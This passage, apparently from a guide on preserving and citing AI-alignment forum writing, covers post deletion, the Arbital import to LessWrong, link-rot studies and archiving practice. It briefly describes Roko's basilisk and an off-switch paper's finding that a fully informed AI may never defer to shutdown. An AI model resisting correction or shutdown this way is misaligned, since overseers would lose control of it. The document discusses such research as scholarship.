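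Comments are easier to lose than posts, because a post's author can delete other people's comments on it. Authors need 50 karma, a score based on other users' votes, to moderate a post on their personal blog and 2,000 to moderate one that LessWrong has promoted to its front page. They can leave a public notice in place of a deleted comment, or remove a whole thread without a trace. LessWrong automatically sends the commenter a private message with the deleted text, so a researcher can try asking them for it.

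Closing an account can remove the name from a post and leave the text. GreaterWrong's list for 26 February 2019, the day of Habryka's announcement, includes a post called "RAISE is launching their MVP", whose author appears as "null". Programmers use that word for a missing value, so most likely the account no longer exists or its owner has deactivated it. The post is still listed with its title, date and comment, but readers can no longer match a citation that uses the old username to the page, and a search for that name may not find the post.

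### The deletion of Roko's post

The best-known deletion on LessWrong took place in 2010, long before the current software, and removed a post by a user called Roko. The post argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it, which Roko saw as a reason not to build that kind of AI. Other users quickly rejected the argument, which later became known as Roko's basilisk.

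Yudkowsky deleted the post himself and banned discussion of the subject. He later wrote on Reddit that he had foolishly yelled at Roko and called him an idiot. He said he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that could harm readers would immediately publish it, and that he had not accepted the argument himself. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* page, the ban lasted several years and was part of a general policy against spreading potentially harmful information. It had ended by October 2015, although moderators could still remove particularly poor discussions.

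The ban drew attention to the post, and people began to write about it on other websites. RationalWiki, a website often critical of LessWrong, put up a copy of the text, which scholars then cited. The bibliography of the journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* lists Roko as the author and 2010 as the year, followed by "deleted by LessWrong" and RationalWiki's address.

That entry is usable because it tells readers that the original is gone and where to find a copy. But its title, "Roko's basilisk/Original Post", is the name of RationalWiki's page and is very unlikely to be what Roko called the post. The entry also attributes the deletion to the website, when Yudkowsky was responsible. More importantly, readers have to trust RationalWiki's copy because LessWrong has no public original to compare it with. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a recent essay that is scathing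 about the idea, instead sends readers to the Internet Archive for the discussions. An archive's copy is better evidence because the archive collects pages automatically and has no stake in the argument.

For several years, most people who wrote about the post had not seen it in its original setting, and the ban kept LessWrong's users from correcting them on the site. Some articles reversed the argument, describing it as a reason to help build the AI. The *Observer* reported a rumour that the discussion had disappeared after a reader had a nervous breakdown. The rumour seems to have grown out of Roko's remark that someone at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had worried badly about the idea and had nightmares.

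Roko's text survived because the deletion made it famous. If an author withdraws an ordinary alignment post with three citations, though, probably nobody will put up a copy, and few people will notice that it is gone.

### Reasons to correct or withdraw a post

Authors have good reasons to change their posts after publication. People read forum posts for years, and a known mistake in a title keeps misleading readers until someone fixes it. Users also keep the copyright in their posts. The LessWrong team wants this because some authors have hesitated to post when they might lose their rights or the chance to publish the work elsewhere later. An author may also want to remove personal details, or technical details that could help someone do harm.

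When a post is deleted as harmful, outsiders can't check that reason without reading the text. This problem came up when LessWrong users argued over Roko's post. One person who had read it thought it was dangerous and said that Roko had come to agree that spreading the idea carried a real risk. But someone in the same discussion warned that, without very strong reasoning, an appeal to AI risk could justify almost anything.

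Readers may need the old text of a post to check whether a critic was fair, or whether the author predicted something before it happened. Other researchers may also have built on the post, and losing it would remove part of their argument.

For mistakes, janus's method works well both for new readers, who see the correction first, and for anyone who needs the original wording, which is still there. It would have been better with a date on the correction, so that readers could tell which citations came before it.

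An author who must remove a post's text from LessWrong can keep the page and replace the text with a notice, as arXiv does for withdrawn papers. The notice should give the original title, the date of withdrawal and a sentence of explanation. The link would still work and the comments would stay in place. The full text may remain available through the history icon, so an author who is withdrawing something harmful should also ask the LessWrong team to hide the old versions.

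## The Arbital migration

When a site fails, every citation to it is at risk, including citations to unedited pages. This nearly happened to Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Its developer stopped work on it in 2017, and its pages moved to LessWrong in 2025.

### Eight years of decay

In 2014, Yudkowsky proposed Arbital to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who began building it early the next year. They hoped to create a successor to Wikipedia in which each page would explain one concept and the software would arrange pages into a course suited to the reader. Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on alignment. Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others contributed too, according to LessWrong.

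Few other people wanted to write for Arbital. At its busiest, it had about a dozen regular contributors and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Andreev shut down the company and arranged to give its software and intellectual property to MIRI. He later thought he could have pushed to move MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum to Arbital, which would have left the forum's posts on the failing site too.

Arbital's pages stayed online but became harder to reach. Its search broke, and restrictions in Google's hosting service made it difficult to fix. By early 2025, nobody could create an account or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

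GreaterWrong had copied Arbital many years earlier, and readers could use that mirror instead to avoid the original's loading problems. It lacked many of Arbital's features, such as the menu for choosing between explanations of a topic, but people found it useful for linking. Others also made copies, including an independent scrape hosted by GitHub and a static copy that lists Arbital's pages and authors.

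These copies protected the text, but existing citations still led to arbital.com.

### What LessWrong imported

RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby announced the import on 20 February 2025 in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The LessWrong team had worked with MIRI to bring over Arbital's public content and many of its features, and had redesigned LessWrong's wiki pages in preparation.

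LessWrong imported some Arbital features only in a limited, read-only form, including guides that led readers through a series of pages, lists of prerequisites, and recorded relationships between pages. It displays them on imported pages to preserve Arbital's structure, but users cannot add them to new pages.

Users can correct and extend the imported pages, although the team set a much higher bar for changes to the best ones, especially those written in one author's voice. A citation to an imported page therefore needs a revision date, like a citation to a LessWrong post.

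A link to a page could later open an essay by a different author because of lenses, which are alternative accounts of the page's topic that readers open from tabs. According to a reply under the announcement, someone who wants to make large changes can write a new lens and leave the earlier authors' work intact. LessWrong orders lenses by how many people like them, and a popular new one can replace the original as the main text. LessWrong also lets people link directly to a lens, so anyone citing one should use that link and name the lens's author.

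The import also seems to have included old drafts. LessWrong's edit history for the page on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, contains several earlier definitions. One draft called a strategy convergent if a few example agents, including an AI that wanted only to make paperclips, would all adopt it. A later draft required the strategy to suit most goals that can be described compactly. The copy of Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* on the GreaterWrong mirror already has the later definition, so the change almost certainly happened on Arbital.

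### The promised redirects

The team said it would redirect arbital.com links to the matching LessWrong pages once Yudkowsky had signed off. It added in a footnote that his approval might require significant changes to the new pages' features and design. The team gave no fixed date but hoped to finish within a few weeks.

A copy of the announcement from July 2025 or later still describes the redirects as a future step. This is only weak evidence of a delay, since people seldom update old announcements. But no later notice appears to confirm that the redirects work, so readers should test an old address before relying on it.

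The redirects need a table that matches each old address to a new one, because the new addresses don't follow a single pattern. The address of *Instrumental convergence* on LessWrong includes the page's old Arbital number, 10g. The address of the imported corrigibility page ends in "corrigibility-1", probably because LessWrong already had a page called "corrigibility". A reader who replaces "arbital.com" with "lesswrong.com" in an old link may reach the wrong page or none.

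### One reference and one link

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied when an AI that shares a person's goals would let that person switch it off. They cited an Arbital page as "Arbital. n.d. Problem of fully updated deference. Accessed: 2024-08-15", which names the website as the author and gives no publication date.

The cited page argues that uncertainty about what humans want won't always stop an AI from resisting being switched off. An uncertain AI may defer to people because they know something it doesn't, but it loses that reason once it has learned everything they can tell it. Garber and colleagues proved a related result in their model: if the AI observes everything the human observes, there is an optimal policy in which it never defers. A reader comparing the two arguments would need to see the page.

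The old address should redirect to the imported page on LessWrong. If it doesn't, the title is enough to find the page, while searching for "Arbital" as the author would be much less useful. LessWrong included the page in a list of 38 recommended Arbital articles, and GreaterWrong's mirror has it under the old short name, "updated_deference".

The access date is more useful than usual here because Garber and colleagues read the page six months before the import, so they cannot have seen any edit made on LessWrong. Arbital's broken logins probably also kept its text from changing in its last years. The mirror therefore probably shows what they read, unless someone edited the page after GreaterWrong copied it.

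The corrigibility page shows how much an imported text can change. A corrigible AI is one that doesn't resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility*, which appeared on LessWrong in November 2018, defined the term with a link to the Arbital article. Arbital's *Corrigibility* is still available on the mirror, so readers can compare it with LessWrong's *Corrigibility* page, which Mateusz Bagiński last edited on 23 March 2025.

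The two texts are almost identical. The mirror contains the typo "could be investigate", which LessWrong's page corrects. Both still contain the unfinished note "explain utility indifference", evidently an author's reminder. Anyone who follows Christiano's reference to LessWrong will find the same argument he linked to in 2018.

The material around the text has changed much more. The mirror shows a reader's objection to the page's account of utility indifference, a proposal for making an AI not care whether someone presses its shutdown button. The page describes an AI that treats the probability of a press as fixed. The reader thought it more accurate to describe an AI that acts as if the button will do nothing. LessWrong still has the original description, but the Alignment Forum's version of the same imported page, *Corrigibility* by Yudkowsky and So8res, showed no discussion comments in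 March 2026. The objection either was not migrated or is somewhere that readers are unlikely to look. LessWrong's page instead lists dozens of posts on corrigibility, many of them written long after the article.

### A 2016 claim with a 2025 date

The import can also make an old page look new. A Social Science Research Council bibliography lists *Instrumental Convergence* as Yudkowsky (2025), published on LessWrong. But the text was written for Arbital years earlier, and it says that "as of 2016" machine learning systems did not seem advanced enough to show the behaviour it predicts.

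A nine-year error in the date matters a great deal for a claim about what AI systems can do. Readers who see only the bibliography might conclude that Yudkowsky still held this view in 2025, or place his article after work that it influenced when studying the history of the idea.

A better entry for an imported page gives both sites:

> Eliezer Yudkowsky (*year of the version read, from the edit history*). "Instrumental convergence". First published on Arbital; imported to LessWrong in February 2025. *Full LessWrong address, and the lens if there are several*. Read on *day, month and year*.

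### The old LessWrong wiki

LessWrong had already absorbed another reference site, its own wiki, which began on the commercial host Wikia. *wiki.lesswrong.com is live* announced that the wiki had moved to LessWrong's domain, along with its pages from Wikia.

In September 2020, the team began moving the wiki again, this time into the tag system of the rebuilt LessWrong. Its policy was to preserve "any substantive content", even if a page suited the new system poorly. LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* divides the pages into three groups:

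| What the team did | Number of pages | Effect on a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the page into a new tag | 76 | The text has a page of its own, which also lists posts on the subject |
| Merged the page with an existing tag | 111 | The current text may combine two sources, and the old wording is in the page's history |
| Kept it as a wiki page only | 386 | The text has a page of its own, without a list of tagged posts |

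The team applied the policy generously, keeping a chat log from April 2009 and what looks like a spare copy of the site's "about" page. According to *Latest and greatest wiki tag updates*, the work took dozens of hours of manual cleanup after the automated cleanup was done.

Merged pages are the hardest to cite. The team first added the old page's revision history to the start of the tag's history, and people then combined the two texts by hand. Until they did, visitors saw only the tag's text and could easily think the team had deleted the older article. Readers who can't find the wording from an old citation on the current page may still find it in the history.

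The team planned to turn the old wiki off eventually. It did not state in its published accounts of the import whether links to wiki.lesswrong.com redirect. The team can add redirects at any time because the address is on LessWrong's own domain, whereas it did not control the original Wikia address.

### The Agent Foundations Forum

MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum closed for different reasons. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Raymond Arnold explained that the site's design made it somewhat difficult to maintain and new researchers harder to bring in.

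At least some of the old posts appear to have moved to the Alignment Forum. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), a paper on decision theory, cites an Alignment Forum post whose ID begins 5bd75cc58225bf067. The ID has no capitals and no letters after f, unlike an ordinary LessWrong ID, and looks like one from MongoDB, a database often used with Meteor.

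The first eight characters of a MongoDB ID give the time the database entry was created, as a base-16 count of seconds since the start of 1970. Here they give 1,540,840,645 seconds, or 19:17 UTC on 29 October 2018, the day the Alignment Forum officially launched. The most likely explanation is that the team copied the old forum's posts into the new database that day and gave them new IDs.

The import of posts from the old forum seems to have kept their original dates. LessWrong's corrigibility page lists a post by jessicata from October 2015, almost three years before the Alignment Forum existed, and it probably came from the old forum. If so, these posts avoided the dating problem that affected Arbital's pages.

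It is undocumented whether old links to agentfoundations.org redirect, and nobody seems to have published a test. Redirects would again need a table matching old IDs to new ones, because the new IDs were apparently created during the import. A reader with a broken link can search for the title on the Alignment Forum. Authors who cite these posts today are better off using the new address, as the decision theory paper does.

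### What a move needs

These moves differ most in who controlled the old address.

| Move | What happened to the text | Who controlled the old address | Do old links redirect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikia to wiki.lesswrong.com | LessWrong imported the wiki | Wikia | Not documented |
| Agent Foundations Forum to Alignment Forum | At least some posts appear to have moved, with new IDs | MIRI at launch; later control not documented | Not documented |
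| Old wiki to LessWrong's tag system | All substantive content moved, and 111 pages were merged | LessWrong | Not documented |
| Arbital to LessWrong | Public pages moved and opened to edits | Probably MIRI | Promised, but not confirmed |

LessWrong's own change of domain was much simpler because the team ran both domains and needed nobody else's cooperation. During its beta, the rebuilt site used lesserwrong.com. In *Leaving beta*, the team promised not to break old links to lesswrong.com if it took over that address. *[Alert] Running Final Migration (possible downtime)* then said that all lesserwrong.com links would redirect to lesswrong.com after a final change lasting about ten minutes.

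Importing Arbital's content required more people to agree. MIRI was due to receive the company's intellectual property, so LessWrong could deal with MIRI and probably didn't have to negotiate with every contributor. If Andreev had closed the company without passing on its assets, the import would have been harder to arrange, even with good copies of the text.

Arbital also needed a host willing to do the work. LessWrong already had a wiki, and its team had wanted more pages that authors would keep up to date. Even so, LessWrong didn't import Arbital until about eight years after Andreev stopped work. A site with less famous authors might not have found a host.

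Existing links to arbital.com depend on control of the domain, though the text does not. Someone has to keep the domain registered and run a server that redirects visitors to the right pages. This costs little, but it has to continue for as long as people read the papers that cite Arbital. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and put anything at the addresses in those papers.

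## Archived copies and link rot

Arbital's text survived because other people had copied it. Most web pages have nobody to arrange a move to another site. Researchers have measured how often web pages cited in scholarly papers disappear, but nobody seems to have done this for alignment posts. Several copies of those posts exist, and some are much more useful than others.

### How often links fail

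Two of the largest studies of links in scholarly papers used the same sample. For *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014), Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues collected more than 3.5 million articles dating from 1997 to 2012 from arXiv, the publisher Elsevier and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The articles contained over a million links to what the researchers called the web at large, which includes blogs, project sites and online debates but not other journal articles. A program requested every address and retried the failures two weeks later.

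arXiv papers had the fewest dead links. *Reference rot in web based scholarly communication* (2015), a summary on a London School of Economics blog, gives a rate of 13% for arXiv papers from 2012, against 22% for Elsevier's and 14% for PubMed Central's. For papers from 2005 the rates were 18%, 41% and 36%.

People usually quote a different result from this study, that one article in five suffers from "reference rot". Among articles with at least one link to the wider web, the share was seven in ten. An article counted as rotten if even one of its links was dead or had no snapshot in a web archive from within 14 days of the article's publication. An article with ten working links could therefore count as rotten because the archives had missed one of them. The figure is a good measure of how hard it is to see what an author saw, but greatly overstates how many pages have gone.

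Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) used the same links to study content drift in *Scholarly Context Adrift*. For each link, they searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot before the article's publication and the first one after it. If the two snapshots matched on four measures of text similarity, the page almost certainly had the same text on the day of publication. Only 30% of the links passed this test. In August 2015, the researchers compared those snapshots with the pages that were still live, 76% of which had changed. For 18% of all the links, they found neither a live page nor a reliable snapshot.

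The 76% drift figure includes very small changes. The comparison covered the text of whole pages, so a new comment under a blog post would count as drift even if the post itself had not changed. Nearly a third of the links led to a site's front page, which its owner expects to change. Under a looser standard of similarity, about 70% of the pages cited in arXiv papers from 2012 were still close to the original. A forum post that keeps attracting comments would nearly always count as drift under the strict standard, although only an edit to the post itself could mislead someone checking a citation.

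The best-known figures for the web as a whole come from Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*. Pew sampled about 90,000 pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter were no longer available, including 38% of those from 2013. Most of the missing pages were on sites that still worked. Pew counted a page as missing only if the server returned one of nine error codes, because many sites block automated visitors, which can make working pages seem unavailable.

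Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) found much heavier losses in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, which followed 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had saved between 1996 and 2021. Half of the addresses stopped working within two years. The half-life was nine years for front pages and one year for pages deeper in a site.

Newer studies of arXiv and AI papers have mostly checked links to data and code. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) covers just over a million arXiv papers in computer science, physics and mathematics, and *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (2022) covers ten leading AI conferences. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) reports an earlier count of links to code-hosting sites in 2.6 million articles from arXiv and PubMed Central.

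| Source | What the researchers checked | Share no longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Links to the wider web in arXiv papers from 2012 | 13% |
| *The Rise of Open Science* | Links to data in arXiv papers, 2011–2021 | 17% |
| *The Rise of Open Science* | Links to methods in the same papers | 13% |
| *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code* | Code repositories of AI conference papers, 2010–2019 | 8% |
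| *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* | Links to code-hosting sites | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | Web pages of all kinds, 2013–2023 | 25% |
| Garg and colleagues | Pages in the Internet Archive, 1996–2021 | 65% |

Although a LessWrong post is a page deep inside a site, the one-year half-life is a poor predictor of how long its link will work. LessWrong still serves posts from its first years, and it is more like a code-hosting site, where one organisation maintains a great many addresses. Links to such sites seldom fail one at a time, but they can all fail together if the host closes, as happened with Google Code and Gitorious. A low rate of dead links today is therefore little evidence of a forum's risk over several decades.

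University websites are not especially safe either. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimated from repeated crawls of German university sites between 2013 and 2021 that about 27% of their addresses turned over each year. An author who puts a PDF of a post on a university page so that Google Scholar can find it should keep another copy elsewhere.

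### What a study of alignment posts would need

None of these studies gives a separate figure for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. A researcher could produce one by collecting every link to the two forums from arXiv papers, requesting each address and looking for a snapshot from around the paper's date. The list should also include arbital.com and the old LessWrong wiki, where dead links are more likely.

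*URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could find 2,338 links marked by hand in 200 arXiv papers. Programs that read only the visible text of a PDF missed a substantial number, because many links are stored in a separate, hidden layer. Combining the text, the hidden layer and the paper's LaTeX source worked best. An author who mentions a forum post in passing may attach the link to a few words, so a count from the visible text would miss these informal citations, which are the least likely to have a full reference.

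The researcher would also have to look at some of the pages. If an author has moved a post back to drafts, the forum might show readers a notice but return the status code for a normal page, so the program would count the link as working.

### LessWrong in the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves dated copies of web pages and displays them through its Wayback Machine. Its staff checked Pew's list of 5.4 million web addresses against the collection. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Internet Archive, 2026) reports that 26% of the pages were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of those. One page in ten was neither online nor archived. Another 18% still worked but had no archived copy, so they would be lost if their sites closed.

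The copies counted in these figures may not be readable. In June 2020, a user who wanted LessWrong's content to last tried to save a page in the Wayback Machine and found that the copy did not display correctly. Archived pages from the EA Forum, which used much of the same code, had the same fault, and a user had reported it there in November 2018.

According to a LessWrong developer, archived copies of the site's pages broke because of the way the pages load data. LessWrong's server sends the browser HTML and a bundle of JavaScript, which runs in the browser and requests more data from the server. When somebody opened an archived copy, the Wayback Machine tried to run the same bundle, which sent its requests to servers that did not exist.

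The developer considered two possible repairs. The Wayback Machine could show only the plain HTML, or LessWrong could change its script so that a failure didn't break the page. Both would work only if the HTML contained the post, so many of the broken snapshots probably still include the text. Readers can try to find it by turning off JavaScript or searching the page's source code for a phrase from the post.

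Until LessWrong fixed the fault, the developer advised people to back up GreaterWrong instead, which would provide most of the benefit. The EA Forum's developer gave the same advice about GreaterWrong's version of that forum. He and a user had settled on this workaround in August 2019.

It is unclear whether LessWrong has fixed the problem. The developer said in 2020 that fixing it had been on his to-do list for a while, and there seems to be no later announcement. The site's code has changed a lot since then, which may have fixed the problem or introduced a new one. The Internet Archive still says that heavy use of JavaScript can limit what it saves, so anyone who saves a LessWrong page should open the copy and check it.

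### What GreaterWrong can and cannot protect

GreaterWrong describes itself as another way to browse LessWrong, the EA Forum and Arbital, with a focus on speed and usability. It runs on its own software, whose source code is public. Its pages depend much less on scripts than LessWrong's, so archives can copy them more reliably.

GreaterWrong is also useful for copying many posts at once. In *why is lesswrong blocking wget and curl scrape*, a user found that LessWrong was blocking wget and curl, two common download programs. Others recommended using GreaterWrong instead, at a slow rate and after emailing its administrator. They also suggested LessWrong's own programming interface, which is probably the best source but requires some programming.

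GreaterWrong fetches its posts from LessWrong and could no longer do so if LessWrong closed. Its operators have made no public promise about how long it would keep showing the posts it had already fetched.

A Wayback Machine snapshot of a GreaterWrong page is much safer than either the mirror or the original forum alone, because the Internet Archive stores it on its own servers and the text stays as it was on the day of the snapshot. A mirror is therefore most valuable as a source for archived copies.

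### The alignment research dataset

Researchers have also copied posts in bulk to study them. The 2022 post "A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research" came with a dataset of alignment writing, including Alignment Forum posts. Its makers had begun downloading some researchers' personal blogs too, but stopped halfway when they realised that the same posts were on the Forum. At readers' suggestion, they added most of the papers listed in earlier issues of a machine learning safety newsletter.

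A dataset like this can preserve wording that an author later changed, since it keeps each text as it was when it was collected. Everyone who downloads the files also has a copy, so closing any one site can't destroy them all. These copies would be a great help to someone trying to restore a lost forum.

The dataset is much less help to someone following a citation, who would have to find it, download it and search for the post. It also lacks posts published after it was collected, unless somebody keeps adding them. The makers and their readers hoped it would grow, but people who rely on a copy can check how recent it is by searching for a few well-known posts from the past year.

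### The links inside a post

An archived post may still be hard to follow if the pages it links to are gone. When a post gives only a bare link and that link dies, the reader may not know what to search for.

Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many LessWrong users read, shows how this happens. In *Archiving your own internet*, croissanthology describes opening decade-old posts and repeatedly reaching error pages. One well-known post, "In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization", answers a Facebook post almost line by line. The Facebook post has disappeared, and so has the page that partly preserved it, so readers know the other side of the argument only from the passages Alexander chose to quote.

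Gwern Branwen has avoided most of this on gwern.net by keeping copies of the pages he links to. *LinkArchive.hs*, the documentation of the program that does it, describes the process:

1. When the software builds a page of the site, it looks up every outside link in a database. It leaves out addresses that match a list of more than 800 patterns. Some of these sites are reliable enough without a copy, such as Wikipedia, and others are impossible to save as a page, such as YouTube.
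2. It adds each new address to the database with the day's date, and the address waits there for the next round of archiving.
3. Before saving a page, it swaps the address for one that gives a better copy. It replaces an arXiv abstract with the paper's PDF, and a LessWrong address with the GreaterWrong one.
4. SingleFile, a browser extension, loads the page and packs its text, images and styling into one HTML file. The software downloads PDFs directly.
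5. It names the file with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the address. The software can then find the copy of any link by repeating the calculation.
6. It puts the address of the local copy into the page on gwern.net. When the page opens in an ordinary browser, a script changes the link back to the original, so most readers visit the live site. Readers without JavaScript get the copy.

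According to its documentation, the program automatically saves only the links it has seen within the past 60 days. If a link waits longer than that, somebody has to archive it by hand. The setting for this limit is called the archive delay, though the name suggests that the program waits 60 days before it saves a page.

In 2023, the archive held about 14,000 copies and took up 47 gigabytes, or roughly 3.4 megabytes per copy. At that average, the 2,000 or so posts that the Alignment Forum had in 2021 would need about 7 gigabytes, so storage is no obstacle to archiving the Forum. The main work is checking the copies, because complicated pages can time out or produce an empty file.

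In *Archiving URLs*, Branwen explains that he keeps local copies of pages and also has them saved in the Internet Archive. He timestamps the local files so that he could show they are not forgeries. A program checks his site for broken links every month, which gives him a chance to find a replacement while search engines may still have the page.

croissanthology used an AI model to compare the two sites and concluded that links on Slate Star Codex have rotted about ten times as much as those on gwern.net. The direction of this result is very plausible, but the size is doubtful. One commenter pointed out that some sites now block automated visitors so thoroughly that they look dead to a link checker, which would inflate the count.

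Few authors will build a system like Branwen's, but bloggers who use WordPress can get much of the benefit from a free plugin. The plugin, described in Automattic's *Fixing Links with the Wayback Machine*, looks for a Wayback Machine copy of every page a blog links to, and requests one if there is none. When a link dies, it sends readers to the copy, and stops if the original page comes back. It also archives the blog's own posts each time the author updates them.

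LessWrong runs on its own software, so it cannot install the plugin, but an alignment researcher who publishes on a WordPress blog and reposts to the forum can. LessWrong's developers could write a similar tool that saves each new post, and the pages it links to, on the day of publication. Later readers would then have the original wording and its context, with no effort from authors. The developers would first need to solve the JavaScript problem so that the saved pages display properly.

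### Sites that block archives

Archiving has become harder since AI companies began collecting text from the web on a large scale. In 2025, Reddit decided to stop the Wayback Machine from saving most of its site. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the explanation in *The Verge* that Reddit had caught AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine's copies. Reddit now lets the Wayback Machine save its front page, but not individual posts, comments or user profiles.

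Reddit's block on the Wayback Machine affects alignment's history because some of the discussion took place on Reddit. Yudkowsky's account of why he deleted Roko's post, for example, is a Reddit comment. Copies made before the block may survive, but an author who cites a Reddit comment today can no longer count on the Wayback Machine to save it, and should therefore quote the important words in full.

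There is no sign that LessWrong has blocked the Internet Archive. But a forum can have good reasons to block crawlers, including the cost of serving them, and a rule against AI crawlers can easily block an archive's crawler too. If LessWrong tightens its rules, it should make an exception for archives. Authors should not assume that a crawler will save their posts.

### Saving a post before citing it

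Jones and colleagues recommended that authors create a snapshot of each web page they cite and refer to it in the paper. For a forum post, this takes a few minutes:

1. Open the post on LessWrong and, using the same ID, on GreaterWrong, and check that the passage you are citing is the same on both.
2. Enter both addresses in Save Page Now, the form on the Wayback Machine's website. The GreaterWrong copy is the one more likely to work.
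3. Open each snapshot in a private browser window. Scroll down to the passage, and check any images, equations or footnotes that it depends on. If neither copy is readable, try another archive, such as Perma.cc, which specialises in saving cited pages.
4. Record the date of the snapshot. The Wayback Machine puts it in the snapshot's address as a row of 14 digits, so 20090508003554 means 8 May 2009, at 35 minutes and 54 seconds past midnight.
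5. Give the LessWrong address and the address of the best snapshot in the reference.

The best time to save a post is the day you read it, because a paper can take a year to appear and a snapshot from the week of publication may show a version that the paper's author never saw. Jones and colleagues had to use publication dates in their study because papers contain no consistent record of when their authors visited a page.

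Unpublished drafts shared through private links are best left unarchived. A commenter on croissanthology's post learned from experience that automatic uploads to the Internet Archive can expose pages protected only by a secret address.

With both addresses, a reference to the post that introduced the logit lens would look like this:

> nostalgebraist (2020). "interpreting GPT: the logit lens". Blog post, LessWrong. *Full LessWrong address, including the post's ID*. Snapshot of *day, month and year*: *full address of the snapshot*.

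If the paper will appear as a web page, its author can also combine the two addresses in a single link. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes this method, called Robust Links, which stores the archived copy's details in the link's code. In the Robust Links demonstration, an arrow beside each reference opens a menu that lets readers go straight to the copy if the original page has disappeared or changed.
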